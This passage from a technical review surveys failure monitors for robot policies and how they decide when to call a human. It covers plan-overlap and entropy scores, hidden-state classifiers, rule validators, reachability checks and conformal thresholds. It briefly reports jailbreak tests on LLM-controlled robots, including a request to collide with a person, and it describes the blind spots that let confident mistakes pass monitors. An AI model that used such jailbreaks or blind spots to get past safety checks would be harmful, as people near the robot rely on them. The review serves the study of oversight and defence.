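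Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, and tested all but the slowest on two tasks with real robots, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best score in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A team that had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

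### Disagreement between successive plans

Many policies execute only the first part of a chunk before planning again. The unused end of the old plan then covers the same moments as the start of the new one, and a monitor can compare the two. For one coordinate of the gripper's position, Seligmann and colleagues' measure is

$$c = \frac{1}{n\,v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,a^{\text{old}}_{R+i}-a^{\text{new}}_{i}\,\bigr|$$

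Here $R$ is the number of old actions the robot has executed, $n$ is the number of overlapping actions, and $v$ is the distance between the highest and lowest positions in the new plan's overlapping part. Dividing by $v$ makes a one-centimetre disagreement count more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. The full score averages $c$ over three coordinates.

Suppose the arm is moving sideways towards a cup's handle. It has executed the first two actions of a six-action plan, leaving four to compare. The positions below are in centimetres.

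| | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 | Action 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the old plan | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| New plan that agrees | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| New plan that disagrees | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The plan that agrees with the old one differs from it by 0, 0, 1 and 0 centimetres, an average of 0.25. It covers 6 centimetres, so $c = 0.25/6 \approx 0.04$. The plan that disagrees sends the arm back the other way and differs from the old one by 0, 4, 8 and 12 centimetres, an average of 6. It also covers 6 centimetres, so $c = 6/6 = 1$.

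A successful robot sometimes changes course too, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score. Each smoothed score is 10% the new value and 90% the previous smoothed score. In the example, one reversal would raise the smoothed score from 0.04 to only 0.14, and seven in a row would raise it above 0.5. The measure can therefore catch a policy that keeps changing course, but one bad plan will barely raise the score.

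Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, had earlier built an overlap measure called STAC into their monitor, Sentinel. It compares whole batches of plans:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{j} \hat D\bigl(P^{\text{old}}_j,\; P^{\text{new}}_{j}\bigr)$$

At each replanning step $j$ up to time $t$, $P^{\text{old}}_j$ and $P^{\text{new}}_j$ are the old and new batches, restricted to the moments they both cover, and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance between them. Because the distances are summed, many small disagreements can together trigger an alarm.

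Agia and colleagues compare batches of plans because two single plans may differ by chance. With the T-shaped block, one plan may go left and the next right. If each batch is split evenly between left and right, the distance between the batches is small.

But comparing batches can raise false alarms. Once the arm has started to the left, nearly all new plans will go left, so the new batch differs from the old one even though nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues found that STAC tends to treat moments when the robot commits to one option as uncertain. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that comparing only the plans the robot follows avoids some of these false alarms.

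In tests by Seligmann and colleagues, a single-plan measure beat STAC in nine of twelve combinations of real task and policy. *SAFE* (2025) also found single-plan measures better on average, in simulation. Neither test was quite fair to STAC, because Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 plans at a time and *SAFE* drew 10, whereas STAC's developers drew up to 256. Larger batches are hard to run fast enough on a real robot. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per decision for STAC with 256 plans, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

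Overlap measures cannot score the first plan of a task because there is no earlier plan to compare it with. They can score later plans before those plans run, but by then the robot has already been moving. They also fail for policies that execute every chunk to the end or predict only one action at a time.

### Spread among plans drawn at the same moment

A monitor can also sample several plans from the policy for one camera view and measure how much they differ, even before the robot first moves. The simplest measure is total variance, which adds up the variance of each number in the plan across the samples. But a policy that has learned two good ways round an obstacle will have high variance even when it is working perfectly.

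Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. For each future time step, FIPER sorts the sampled actions into bins and measures how evenly they fill them:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \hat E\bigl(a_i^{(1)},\dots,a_i^{(B)}\bigr)$$

where $B$ is the number of sampled plans, $H$ is the number of actions in each, and $\hat E$ is the estimated entropy. Suppose that four of eight plans put the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and the other four put it 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight plans are instead spread evenly between 7 centimetres left and 7 centimetres right, the variance falls to 21. With each plan in its own bin, the entropy rises to 3 bits. Entropy thus identifies the second policy as the less certain one, while variance points to the first.

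Seligmann and colleagues tested this entropy score on real robots without FIPER's other half. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor finds most failures with few false alarms. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of runs that failed. The entropy score ranged from 0.31 on a drawer task with π0.5 to 0.98 on a kitchen task with X-VLA, another VLA. This range suggests a team would have to test the signal on its own robot and tasks before relying on it.

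Engineers can also train several copies of a policy separately, as an ensemble, and compare their plans for the same scene. The copies tend to disagree where the demonstrations left the right action unclear, whereas plans from a single policy can vary because people demonstrated the task in several ways. EnsembleDAgger used disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to call an expert. But an ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a policy, which is a serious obstacle for a VLA with billions of parameters. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison for this reason, and because random network distillation had done better in earlier work.

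Sampling several plans from a single policy also takes time. According to *SAFE*, drawing ten plans instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times.

### A classifier on the policy's hidden states

*SAFE* describes a monitor, also called SAFE, that learns what failure looks like from examples. When its developers plotted a VLA's last-layer features during simulated tasks, the features from failing runs gathered in one region, even when the tasks were different. In one run, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot. The developers then trained a small network $g$ to recognise such features $e_\tau$. One version adds up its outputs over the run:

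$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, so the total can only rise. A second version uses a network with memory. Both versions take less than a millisecond.

SAFE needs both successful and failed runs, but like *Foresight*, it needs only a label for each run's final outcome. For the real-robot test, SAFE's developers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in total. Other teams may not be able to let a robot fail that often.

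In return, SAFE can work on tasks it has not seen. In simulation, the version with the running total averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.81 on its training tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best competing method, which measured distances between features, fell from 0.81 to 0.74. With one VLA, however, the plain variance of ten sampled plans did slightly better than SAFE on new tasks.

SAFE can score a plan before it runs because the policy computes the necessary features while making the plan. In the real-robot examples, however, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The developers marked the time of each failure by hand and found that SAFE could sometimes raise an alarm before that time.

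Researchers have since varied the design. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes SAFE-CAST, which adds contrasting images and instructions to prepare the classifier for changed conditions, and ActProbe, which predicts the outcome from the instruction and from the size and consistency of the actions. *VLA-Scope* itself uses logistic regression, which is simple enough to show how much the actions and the hidden states each contributed to a failure score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also examines internal features, borrowing from research on detecting language models' false statements from their hidden states.

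### Checking the plan while it runs

Between one plan and the next, a robot may execute dozens of actions without using its new camera images. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, use those images to monitor the plan in progress. They add a small network that predicts how the policy's visual features should change after each action, then compare this with the change the camera shows:

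$$E_t = 1 - \cos\bigl(\Delta\hat z_t,\; \Delta z_t\bigr)$$

The score is 0 when the predicted change $\Delta\hat z_t$ and the actual change $\Delta z_t$ point the same way, and 2 when they are opposite. VLA-Corrector reacts only if the score stays well above its recent median for several steps. It then discards the rest of the plan and steers the policy's next plan towards correcting the error, without calling a human.

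Pan and colleagues trained the network on ordinary demonstrations, so they needed no failed runs. Like Ward and colleagues' prediction error, their score can't be used to judge a plan before it runs.

On a real arm, with 180 trials per method, VLA-Corrector raised the success rate from 56% to 73%. The gain was largest when someone moved the objects during the task, where success rose from 40% to 68%. On a simulated benchmark, success rose from 65.4% to 73.1%, but making the policy replan more often, for the same computing time, reached 69.4%. Roughly half of the simulated gain may come from more frequent replanning. These success rates measure the alarm and the correction together, so a supervisor can't work out from them how many alarms would be false. Pan and colleagues do show that failed runs triggered more alarms than successful ones.

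The six systems compare as follows.

| System | Signal | Needs failed runs? | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Overlap between batches of plans, plus a VLM that watches video | No | Overlap: before each plan except the first. VLM: after movement |
| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliar observations, in its best version | No | Before each plan |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and entropy of sampled plans | No | Before each plan, summed with recent scores |
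| SAFE | Classifier on hidden states | Yes | Before each plan, using the run so far |
| VLA-FAIL | Feature distance and overlap between single plans | No | Distance: before each plan. Overlap: before each plan except the first |
| VLA-Corrector | Predicted and actual visual change | No | Only after movement has begun |

Like *Foresight*, the papers Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, SAFE and VLA-FAIL test detection by scoring an alarm on whether the whole run failed, not on whether the plan that triggered it was bad.

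### Familiar mistakes and harmless surprises

The main objection to these monitors is that a policy can make a familiar mistake with complete consistency, or succeed in a new situation. The tests support both parts of this objection, but more strongly for some signals than for others.

Harmless novelty triggers false alarms mainly in detectors based on feature distance. Agia and colleagues had two simulated robots close a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unusual the scene looked raised an alarm in every successful run, while the best version of STAC did so in 7% of them.

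On the T-shaped block, however, a feature-distance detector performed well because unfamiliar scenes usually led to failure. Familiarity is a more useful signal when the policy copes poorly with new situations. *SAFE* found a similar effect with new tasks. On one simulated benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 for tasks in its training set but 0.53 for new ones, hardly better than guessing. Each of the two robots in that benchmark had only one new task, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

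Xu and colleagues had the same trouble on real robots. They set thresholds using familiar scenes, then crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or swapped a white or grey towel for a green one. Most of their scores then flagged so many runs that sometimes hardly any successful run passed. They point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting the threshold with successful runs from the changed scene helped, but a team can do that only if it knows about the change beforehand.

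Familiar mistakes are harder to detect because they can escape several signals at once. When Agia and colleagues changed scenes in ways that mostly made the robot stall, drift or confidently do the wrong thing, STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

The cup from Wu and colleagues' experiment shows why. Half of the policy's demonstrations used the rim grasp, so for a plan that does the same, the features should lie close to the training data and successive plans should agree. Repeated draws should form two groups, one at the handle and one at the rim. None of these signals would flag the plan, even though it would put the robot's fingers in the guest's water.

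A classifier like SAFE could learn to reject the rim grasp if its training labels marked that grasp as a failure. But those labels would be wrong when the handle is oily, as they were for Wu and colleagues' classifier.

### Combining signals and checking the task

The usual solution is to combine signals that fail in different ways. FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are uncertain, so it should not flag a strange scene that the policy handles confidently. For the same reason, it can miss a confident mistake in a strange scene, or erratic behaviour in a familiar one. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was more accurate and faster than earlier methods across five simulated and real environments.

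VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the feature distance or the overlap measure is too high, which should catch more failures but also combines the false alarms of both. Seligmann and colleagues say that only the combination works well on nearly all tasks, but their results are less clear. Across the twelve combinations of real task and policy, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.86 for both signals together and 0.89 for the overlap measure alone. Adding the feature distance helped on the drawer task and often gave an earlier warning, but it lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.74 on the kitchen task with π0.5. A second signal can make a monitor worse if it is unreliable on the task.

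Neither combination is much help in catching the fingers in the water, because a familiar and stable plan passes both. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel uses STAC to check for erratic plans and a VLM to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on a description of the task, a video of the run so far and the time limit. Either check can stop the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps this division between erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

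Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across the experiments, 18% more than either of its two detectors alone. Combining them helped most with the failures that STAC was worst at detecting. STAC alone caught 44% of these, and the two together caught 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. The VLM found only 77% of the erratic failures in the box task, and when it received a single image instead of a video, it classified every run as a failure.

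Agia and colleagues also had a real robot push a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC caught eight of the failures, the VLM caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Each failed run changes the detection rate by ten percentage points, so the perfect rate is weaker evidence than it looks.

The VLM took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this because a stalled robot is rarely urgent, and newer models may well be faster. But a faster model would still need a video of the robot moving, so it could not stop the fingers from entering the water. To make the same check before the robot moves, a monitor would have to predict the outcome, as FOREWARN does.

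## When can a plan be checked against explicit rules?

Engineers can check a plan against explicit rules if they can write down what each action requires, what it changes, and what the robot must achieve or avoid. A program can then identify which step breaks a rule, which a learned score can't do.

Rules work best on plans made of named steps, such as "open the cupboard". For a plan made of gripper positions, they mostly cover where the arm may go and how fast.

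### Working through a plan step by step

A validator is a program that tracks how a plan would change the robot's surroundings. It needs a written description of each action, with the preconditions that must hold before the action starts and the effects it has. It also needs the initial state $s_0$, the goal $G$ and any safety constraints $S$. A plan $a_1,\dots,a_T$ passes if

$$s_{t-1} \models \text{pre}(a_t)\ \text{ and }\ s_t \models S\ \text{ for every step } t, \qquad \text{and } s_T \models G$$

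Here $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, $\text{pre}(a_t)$ is the list of preconditions, and $\models$ means "satisfies".

Suppose a one-armed robot must put a cup in a cupboard and leave the door closed. At the start, the cup is on the table, the robot's hand is empty and the door is closed. A language model generates a four-step plan.

| Step | Preconditions | State before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
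| 1. Pick up the cup | Hand empty, cup within reach | Hand empty, cup on table | Passes |
| 2. Open the cupboard | Hand empty, door closed | Hand holding cup, door closed | **Fails** |
| 3. Put the cup in the cupboard | Hand holding cup, door open | | Not reached |
| 4. Close the cupboard | Hand empty, door open | | Not reached |

The plan fails at step 2 because the robot needs its only hand to open the door. If it opens the cupboard before picking up the cup, all four steps are possible and the plan reaches the goal. If the corrected plan left out the last step, the other three would still be possible, but the door would stay open.

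Safety constraints apply at every step of the plan. Suppose the robot must not hold glass while a child is in the kitchen. If the cup is glass and a child is there, the corrected plan fails as soon as the robot picks up the cup, even though the robot is physically able to do so.

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts plans into the same three groups. A plan is "unsafe" if it breaks a precondition or a safety constraint, "safe but not goal" if it breaks neither but misses the goal, and "valid" if it passes every check. In the paper's main tests, "unsafe" mostly meant a broken precondition, so the rejected plans were usually impossible to carry out rather than dangerous.

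The SafeInferCom system checks a plan while a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working before it answers, is still developing it. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", SafeInferCom pauses it, has it list its planned steps so far, and runs the validator on them. SafeInferCom accepts a valid plan at once and lets the model continue with a safe but incomplete one. If the plan is unsafe, it tells the model which step failed and why. If the same error appears at three checks in a row, it instructs the model to revise the whole plan.

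The tests used 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. The table gives the percentage solved by each of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Model size (parameters) | Model alone | Feedback after each finished plan | SafeInferCom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| 14 billion | 54.8 | 83.2 | 78.2 | 90.8 |
| 32 billion | 82.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 98.4 |

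Checking finished plans works about as well as checking unfinished ones, so most of the benefit comes from having a validator at all. The models needed the outside check because they rarely noticed their own errors. On average, they revised fewer than 37% of unsafe drafts by the next check. They also discarded good plans. In 84% of its failed answers on one type of puzzle, the largest model had already produced a valid plan.

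Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that doesn't use a language model, solved all 500 puzzles, so a robot with a complete written description of its task may not need a language model to plan. Xu, Fan and colleagues think their method is more useful where a validator exists but no ready-made planner does, as in VirtualHome, a simulated household. There, SafeInferCom raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59%.

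A message giving the failing step and the reason it failed would also be useful to a supervisor. But SafeInferCom never calls one, even if the model repeats the same error until the computing budget runs out.

### Language models as judges

Few households could list every hazard as a precondition, so some systems have a language model read the planned steps and judge them.

*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for safety risks, gives its judge a prompt containing the planned actions, a description of what the robot sees and a single criterion. The judge must answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" without making assumptions or applying other criteria. This narrow task makes the verdict easier to check, but a plan can meet the one criterion and still be dangerous in another way.

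Other systems divide the work among several models. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SAFER, in which one model plans the task, another adds safety checks, and a third scores the plan. The survey argues that this separation reduces shared errors, although models with similar training could still overlook the same hazard.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a system that combines a validator with a judge. The validator runs an ordinary precondition check, then a language model judges whether the plan obeys written rules such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". RuleGraph starts with one plan per rule and merges the plans in stages, checking each merged plan against all the rules it must now satisfy. The judge never sees the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe,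 so a persuasive explanation can't affect the verdict.

RuleGraph also splits up the user's request so that the robot can refuse a harmful part and still do the rest. On 97 long instructions that mixed safe and harmful parts, no attack succeeded, and the robot completed the legitimate task in 84% of cases. With only 97 instructions tested, the true attack success rate could still be about 3%.

A correct verdict is useful only if the robot acts on it. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) therefore examines missed hazards and false alarms separately from unsafe actions that follow a correct hazard warning.

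### A model writes the rules and a program applies them

A language model can also write the rules and leave the checking to an ordinary program, which always gives the same verdict on the same plan. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built such a system, RoboGuard, and tested it on a wheeled robot. They gave it three general rules, which were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the places and objects the robot has found. It then writes specific rules for that map in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. For example,

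$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 1})$$

means that the robot must never go to region 1. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had earlier chosen this notation for robot safety because it can express many kinds of rule and each formula has only one meaning.

A program turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. It feeds the plan to the automaton one action at a time and approves the plan if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

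The model that writes the rules doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't easily get it to drop them. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared in advance succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. In tests of 35 harmful requests on the real robot, the same kind of attack always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it.

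RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but these were requests such as inspecting a plant or finding somewhere to sit, which hardly resemble the harmful ones, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms in less clear-cut cases.

The automaton applies its formulas correctly, so RoboGuard's failures came from missing or wrong formulas. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Taheri and colleagues also found incomplete and incorrect formulas when they gave RoboGuard long mixed instructions. In one case, it accepted a plan that left an oven on with its door open.

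Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, apply the same division of work to physical movement. In one example, a robot carries a lobster in a pan. A VLM writes a short program that measures the pan's tilt and raises an alarm if the pan tilts past a limit such as 15°. A tracking system supplies the positions of points on the pan, so the program can run continuously without querying the VLM again.

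Zhou and colleagues compared Code-as-Monitor with DoReMi, which repeatedly asks a VLM whether the task is going well. A simulated robot that had to sweep half of a group of blocks into an area succeeded in 75% of trials with Code-as-Monitor and 17% with DoReMi. On a real robot, while someone moved or removed the objects it was handling, the success rates were 90–97% with Code-as-Monitor and 60–87% with DoReMi. They did not measure how many alarms were correct.

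Wan and colleagues point out that Code-as-Monitor checks whether the generated program runs, but not whether its rule matches the task. For example, a 15° tilt limit may keep a lobster in a pan but still let a full cup spill.

Code-as-Monitor checks the robot while it moves. A monitor could apply the same rule beforehand if it had a prediction of the pan's tilt $\theta_t$ at each moment. It could then compute what Wan and colleagues call a satisfaction margin, which for this rule is

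$$\rho = \min_t\,(15^\circ - \theta_t)$$

If the tilt limit is 15°, a plan with a predicted maximum tilt of 12° has a margin of 3°, and one predicted to reach 20° has a margin of −5°. Unlike most learned scores, this margin has a physical meaning. But it is only as accurate as the prediction, so one method that Wan and colleagues describe adds an error range based on the predictor's past mistakes.

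### Could the arm touch someone?

When a plan consists of movements, a reachability check computes every position the robot could occupy while following it, allowing for errors in how closely the robot tracks the plan. It does the same for people and moving objects. A collision is possible if

$$C_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap C_{\text{object}}(t) \neq \emptyset$$

for some time $t$, where $C(t)$ is the space that the robot or object could occupy at that time. The check rejects a plan if the two spaces overlap at any moment when contact would be unsafe.

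Suppose a camera locates a person's hand to within 2 centimetres, and the hand can move at up to 2 metres per second. After 0.2 seconds, the hand could be up to 42 centimetres from its measured position. If the gripper follows its plan to within 1 centimetre, the plan fails the check when it puts the gripper less than 43 centimetres from that position at that moment. By the end of the four-second plan in the cup experiment, the required distance would grow to about eight metres, so hardly any plan near a person would pass.

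The usual solution is to verify a short piece of the plan together with a stopping manoeuvre at its end. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes PACS, a system that does this for diffusion policies and VLAs. PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth path and can repeat the check up to 1,000 times a second. The robot starts the next piece only if both the piece and the stop after it pass, so it always has a verified stop available. If either fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed.

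PACS brakes along the planned path instead of swerving, which can take the arm into positions the policy never saw in training, where its next plan may be poor. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, PACS averaged a 69% or 72% success rate, depending on the safety rule, compared with 4% for a method that steers the arm away from danger and 91% for an unprotected controller. An unprotected version of PACS, marked "off", averaged 70%, which suggests that most of the drop from 91% came from how PACS converts chunks into paths rather than from its safety stops.

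For vehicles and other mobile robots, Wan and colleagues describe reachability-based trajectory design, which does much of the calculation before the robot sets off. Every candidate path ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new path passes the check, the robot follows the last verified path to its end and stops. Stopping also gives a supervisor time to decide what to do, if the task can wait.

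These methods reject some safe plans because they assume the worst case. The person in the example may be sitting still, but the check has to allow for a sudden reach towards the gripper. The calculation also tends to overestimate the space the robot could occupy, because an underestimate could miss a collision. PACS can relax the rule for tasks that need contact, such as feeding someone, and allow a touch if the arm's kinetic energy is below the threshold for pain or injury.

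### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees depend on the written rules, what the robot perceives, and the description of how things move. In a demonstration by Xu, Fan and colleagues, a vision-language model converted a photograph of some blocks into the initial state for the validator. If the model misidentified which block was on top, the validator could approve an impossible plan. Xu, Fan and colleagues exclude perception errors, omissions from the description and failures of physical execution from their guarantee.

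RoboGuard can't protect a person who isn't on its map. In one test, the user told the robot to find someone and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore, and wrote a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had found them.

PACS relies on correct limits for measurement error, tracking error and people's speed. An arm carrying something heavier than the calculation assumes may need a longer distance to stop. Camera-based systems may not have a fixed limit on measurement error. Wan and colleagues describe one method whose limit holds only with high probability, and only in conditions close to its training data.

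A guarantee about the steps also doesn't cover the movements that carry them out. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions. The corrected cupboard plan would pass the rule check even if the arm knocked a glass off the table on its way to the cup. Checking the steps and the movements separately would help, but only if the movement check accounted for the glass.

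### Rules for what the user wants

Rules can cover task success if a program can test for it, for example by checking whether the cup is in the cupboard. They can cover a harm if someone has listed it in advance or if it depends only on distance, speed or force. They cover the user's wishes only if someone has written those wishes into the rules.

The guest's cup of water is hard to cover with a fixed rule. A rule that the robot must keep its fingers outside the cup would catch the rim grasp, if the system can accurately predict where the fingers will go. But it would also wrongly reject that grasp when the handle is oily. A language model could write a new rule for each request, much as RoboGuard does for each map, but the verdict would then depend on the model's judgement of what the user wants.

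A written rule has an advantage over a learned score because a person can read it and correct it before the robot moves. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this in SafeGate, a system that compares each command with a library of hazards and asks the user to add an entry when a dangerous task isn't covered. The paper reports that this worked on a real robot but gives no success rate for it. SafeGate also has to recognise that the task is dangerous, without a rule to go by, before it can ask.

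## When is a score bad enough to call a human?

A robot should call a human when the harm the call is likely to prevent outweighs the trouble of asking. If a failure would do serious harm, that can mean calling when the risk is below 1%, which is too small for most monitors to measure. Engineers therefore usually choose an error rate they can tolerate and use recorded plans to find the score that matches it.

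### What a call is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that a plan is bad, $L$ the loss it would cause, $h$ the chance that the person prevents that loss, and $c$ the cost of asking, including the delay and the interruption. The robot should ask if

$$p\,h\,L > c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{c}{h\,L}$$

Suppose the robot has to carry a full cup past an open laptop. A spill would be 200 times as bad as asking a person, and the person would prevent the spill four times out of five. The robot should then ask whenever the risk of a spill exceeds 1/(0.8 × 200), or 0.625%. If there is no laptop and a spill would only wet the table, which is 10 times as bad as asking, the robot should ask above 12.5%. A plan with a 5% risk of a spill would therefore justify a call only if the laptop is there.

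Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace this reasoning to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Later "learning to defer" methods also account for the human's mistakes, as $h$ does here. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much intervening now would improve the outcome, which can't be determined from the probability of failure alone. They add that there is no standard way to estimate this improvement yet.

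The hardest number to obtain is $p$, because checking it takes many plans. A predicted risk of 0.625% is accurate if about one in 160 plans with that prediction turns out bad. If an engineer tried 160 such plans and none failed, the true rate could still be almost 2%. The engineer would need about 480 plans without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.625%.

Many monitors don't output a probability. The feature distance in VLA-FAIL, for example, has no upper limit. A language model can state its confidence as a percentage, but the percentage may be wrong. Lin and colleagues tested four language models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

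### A threshold from 19 good plans

Conformal prediction can set a threshold even if the scores aren't probabilities. An engineer collects plans known to be acceptable and that the monitor did not train on, and has the monitor score each one for badness. If there are 19 such plans and the engineer wants false alarms on at most 10% of good plans, the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

To see why, add a new acceptable plan to the 19 and sort all 20 by score. If the new plan comes from the same pool as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions. It scores above the 18th of the original plans only if it lands in one of the top two positions, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general formula for $N$ examples and an error limit $\varepsilon$:

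$$k = \bigl\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \bigr\rceil, \qquad \Pr\bigl(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest score, and the brackets mean rounding up.

If the three highest of the 19 scores are 0.41, 0.47 and 0.62, the robot calls a person about any plan that scores above 0.47. This threshold is meaningful only relative to the other scores. If the monitor's developer doubled every score, the threshold would double too, and the robot would call a person about the same plans.

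*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* calibrated its monitors on 19 successful runs per task, with a 5% limit. With those numbers, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th score, which is the highest from any calibration run. A single unusual run can therefore make the monitor much less sensitive.

The "+1" in the formula matters when examples are few. With ten good plans and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold should be the tenth smallest score. Using the ninth, which is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, would cause false alarms on 2 in 11 good plans, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in the scene, leaves out this correction and treats its error limit as approximate.

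### Limiting missed failures takes examples of failure

A threshold based on good plans limits only false alarms. A monitor that scored plans at random would also meet the 10% limit, but it would catch only 10% of the bad plans.

To limit missed failures, an engineer needs recorded bad plans. If the threshold is the lowest score among $N$ bad plans, a new bad plan has a 1 in $N+1$ chance of scoring lower still and being missed. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 bad plans. With fewer, the robot can guarantee 1% only by calling a human for every plan. A 1% limit on false alarms requires 99 good plans for the same reason, but good plans are usually easier to collect. If 5% of a robot's plans are bad, it must propose about 2,000 plans to produce 99 bad ones.

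A looser limit needs far fewer examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, ask whether 30 examples of danger are enough to build a warning system that misses at most 5% of dangerous situations. Testing a finished system on those 30 examples would not prove that it meets this limit, because a system that misses 5% would still catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. Conformal prediction can provide the 5% limit from the same 30 examples because it makes a weaker claim, which is that each new danger has at most a 5% chance of going undetected, though the misses may come in clusters.

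Whether clusters of failed warnings matter depends on who relies on the system. Luo and colleagues think the weaker claim is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once. Luo and colleagues found little clustering in two sets of real driving data.

The limit on missed failures holds no matter how poorly the monitor's score predicts failure, since a poor score only causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues tested a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects, and false alarms stayed below 1% in many of the setups.

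Feldman and colleagues get their examples from people who watch a robot's runs and stop each one when it starts to look unsafe. Their monitor measures how close the robot is to the nearest situation in which someone stopped a run, and warns if the distance is below a threshold. They calculate the threshold from the same stopped runs, so they don't have to set any aside for calibration. This helps when there are only about 25 failures, though with 25 they can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4%. What counts as unsafe depends on the people who stop the runs, so the monitor will be more cautious if they are.

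An engineer who limits both missed bad plans and false alarms may find that no single threshold meets both limits. Suppose catching 95% of bad plans requires calling a person about every plan that scores above 0.30, but the limit on false alarms allows calls only above 0.47. The engineer then has to give up one of the limits or build a monitor that separates good plans from bad ones more clearly. A monitor with three verdicts could label plans that score between 0.30 and 0.47 "unsure", but calling a person about all of them would still exceed the limit on false alarms.

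### What the guarantee covers

The 10% limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over many repetitions of the procedure, each with a new set of 19 calibration plans. An engineer has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. Feldman and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate for a single set follows a known probability distribution. For 19 plans and a 10% limit, this distribution gives a 42% chance that the true rate is above 10%, and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. With 199 plans, the chance that it is above 20% is almost zero.

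The limit also applies only to the average across different kinds of plans. If half of a robot's good plans involve mugs and half involve wine glasses, a false-alarm rate of 2% for mugs and 18% for glasses meets the 10% limit. Someone who only asks for wine would get false alarms at nearly twice that limit. Luo and colleagues use a version of conformal prediction that sets a separate limit for each category, in their case safe and unsafe situations. The same method could set separate limits for mugs and glasses, but would need enough examples of each.

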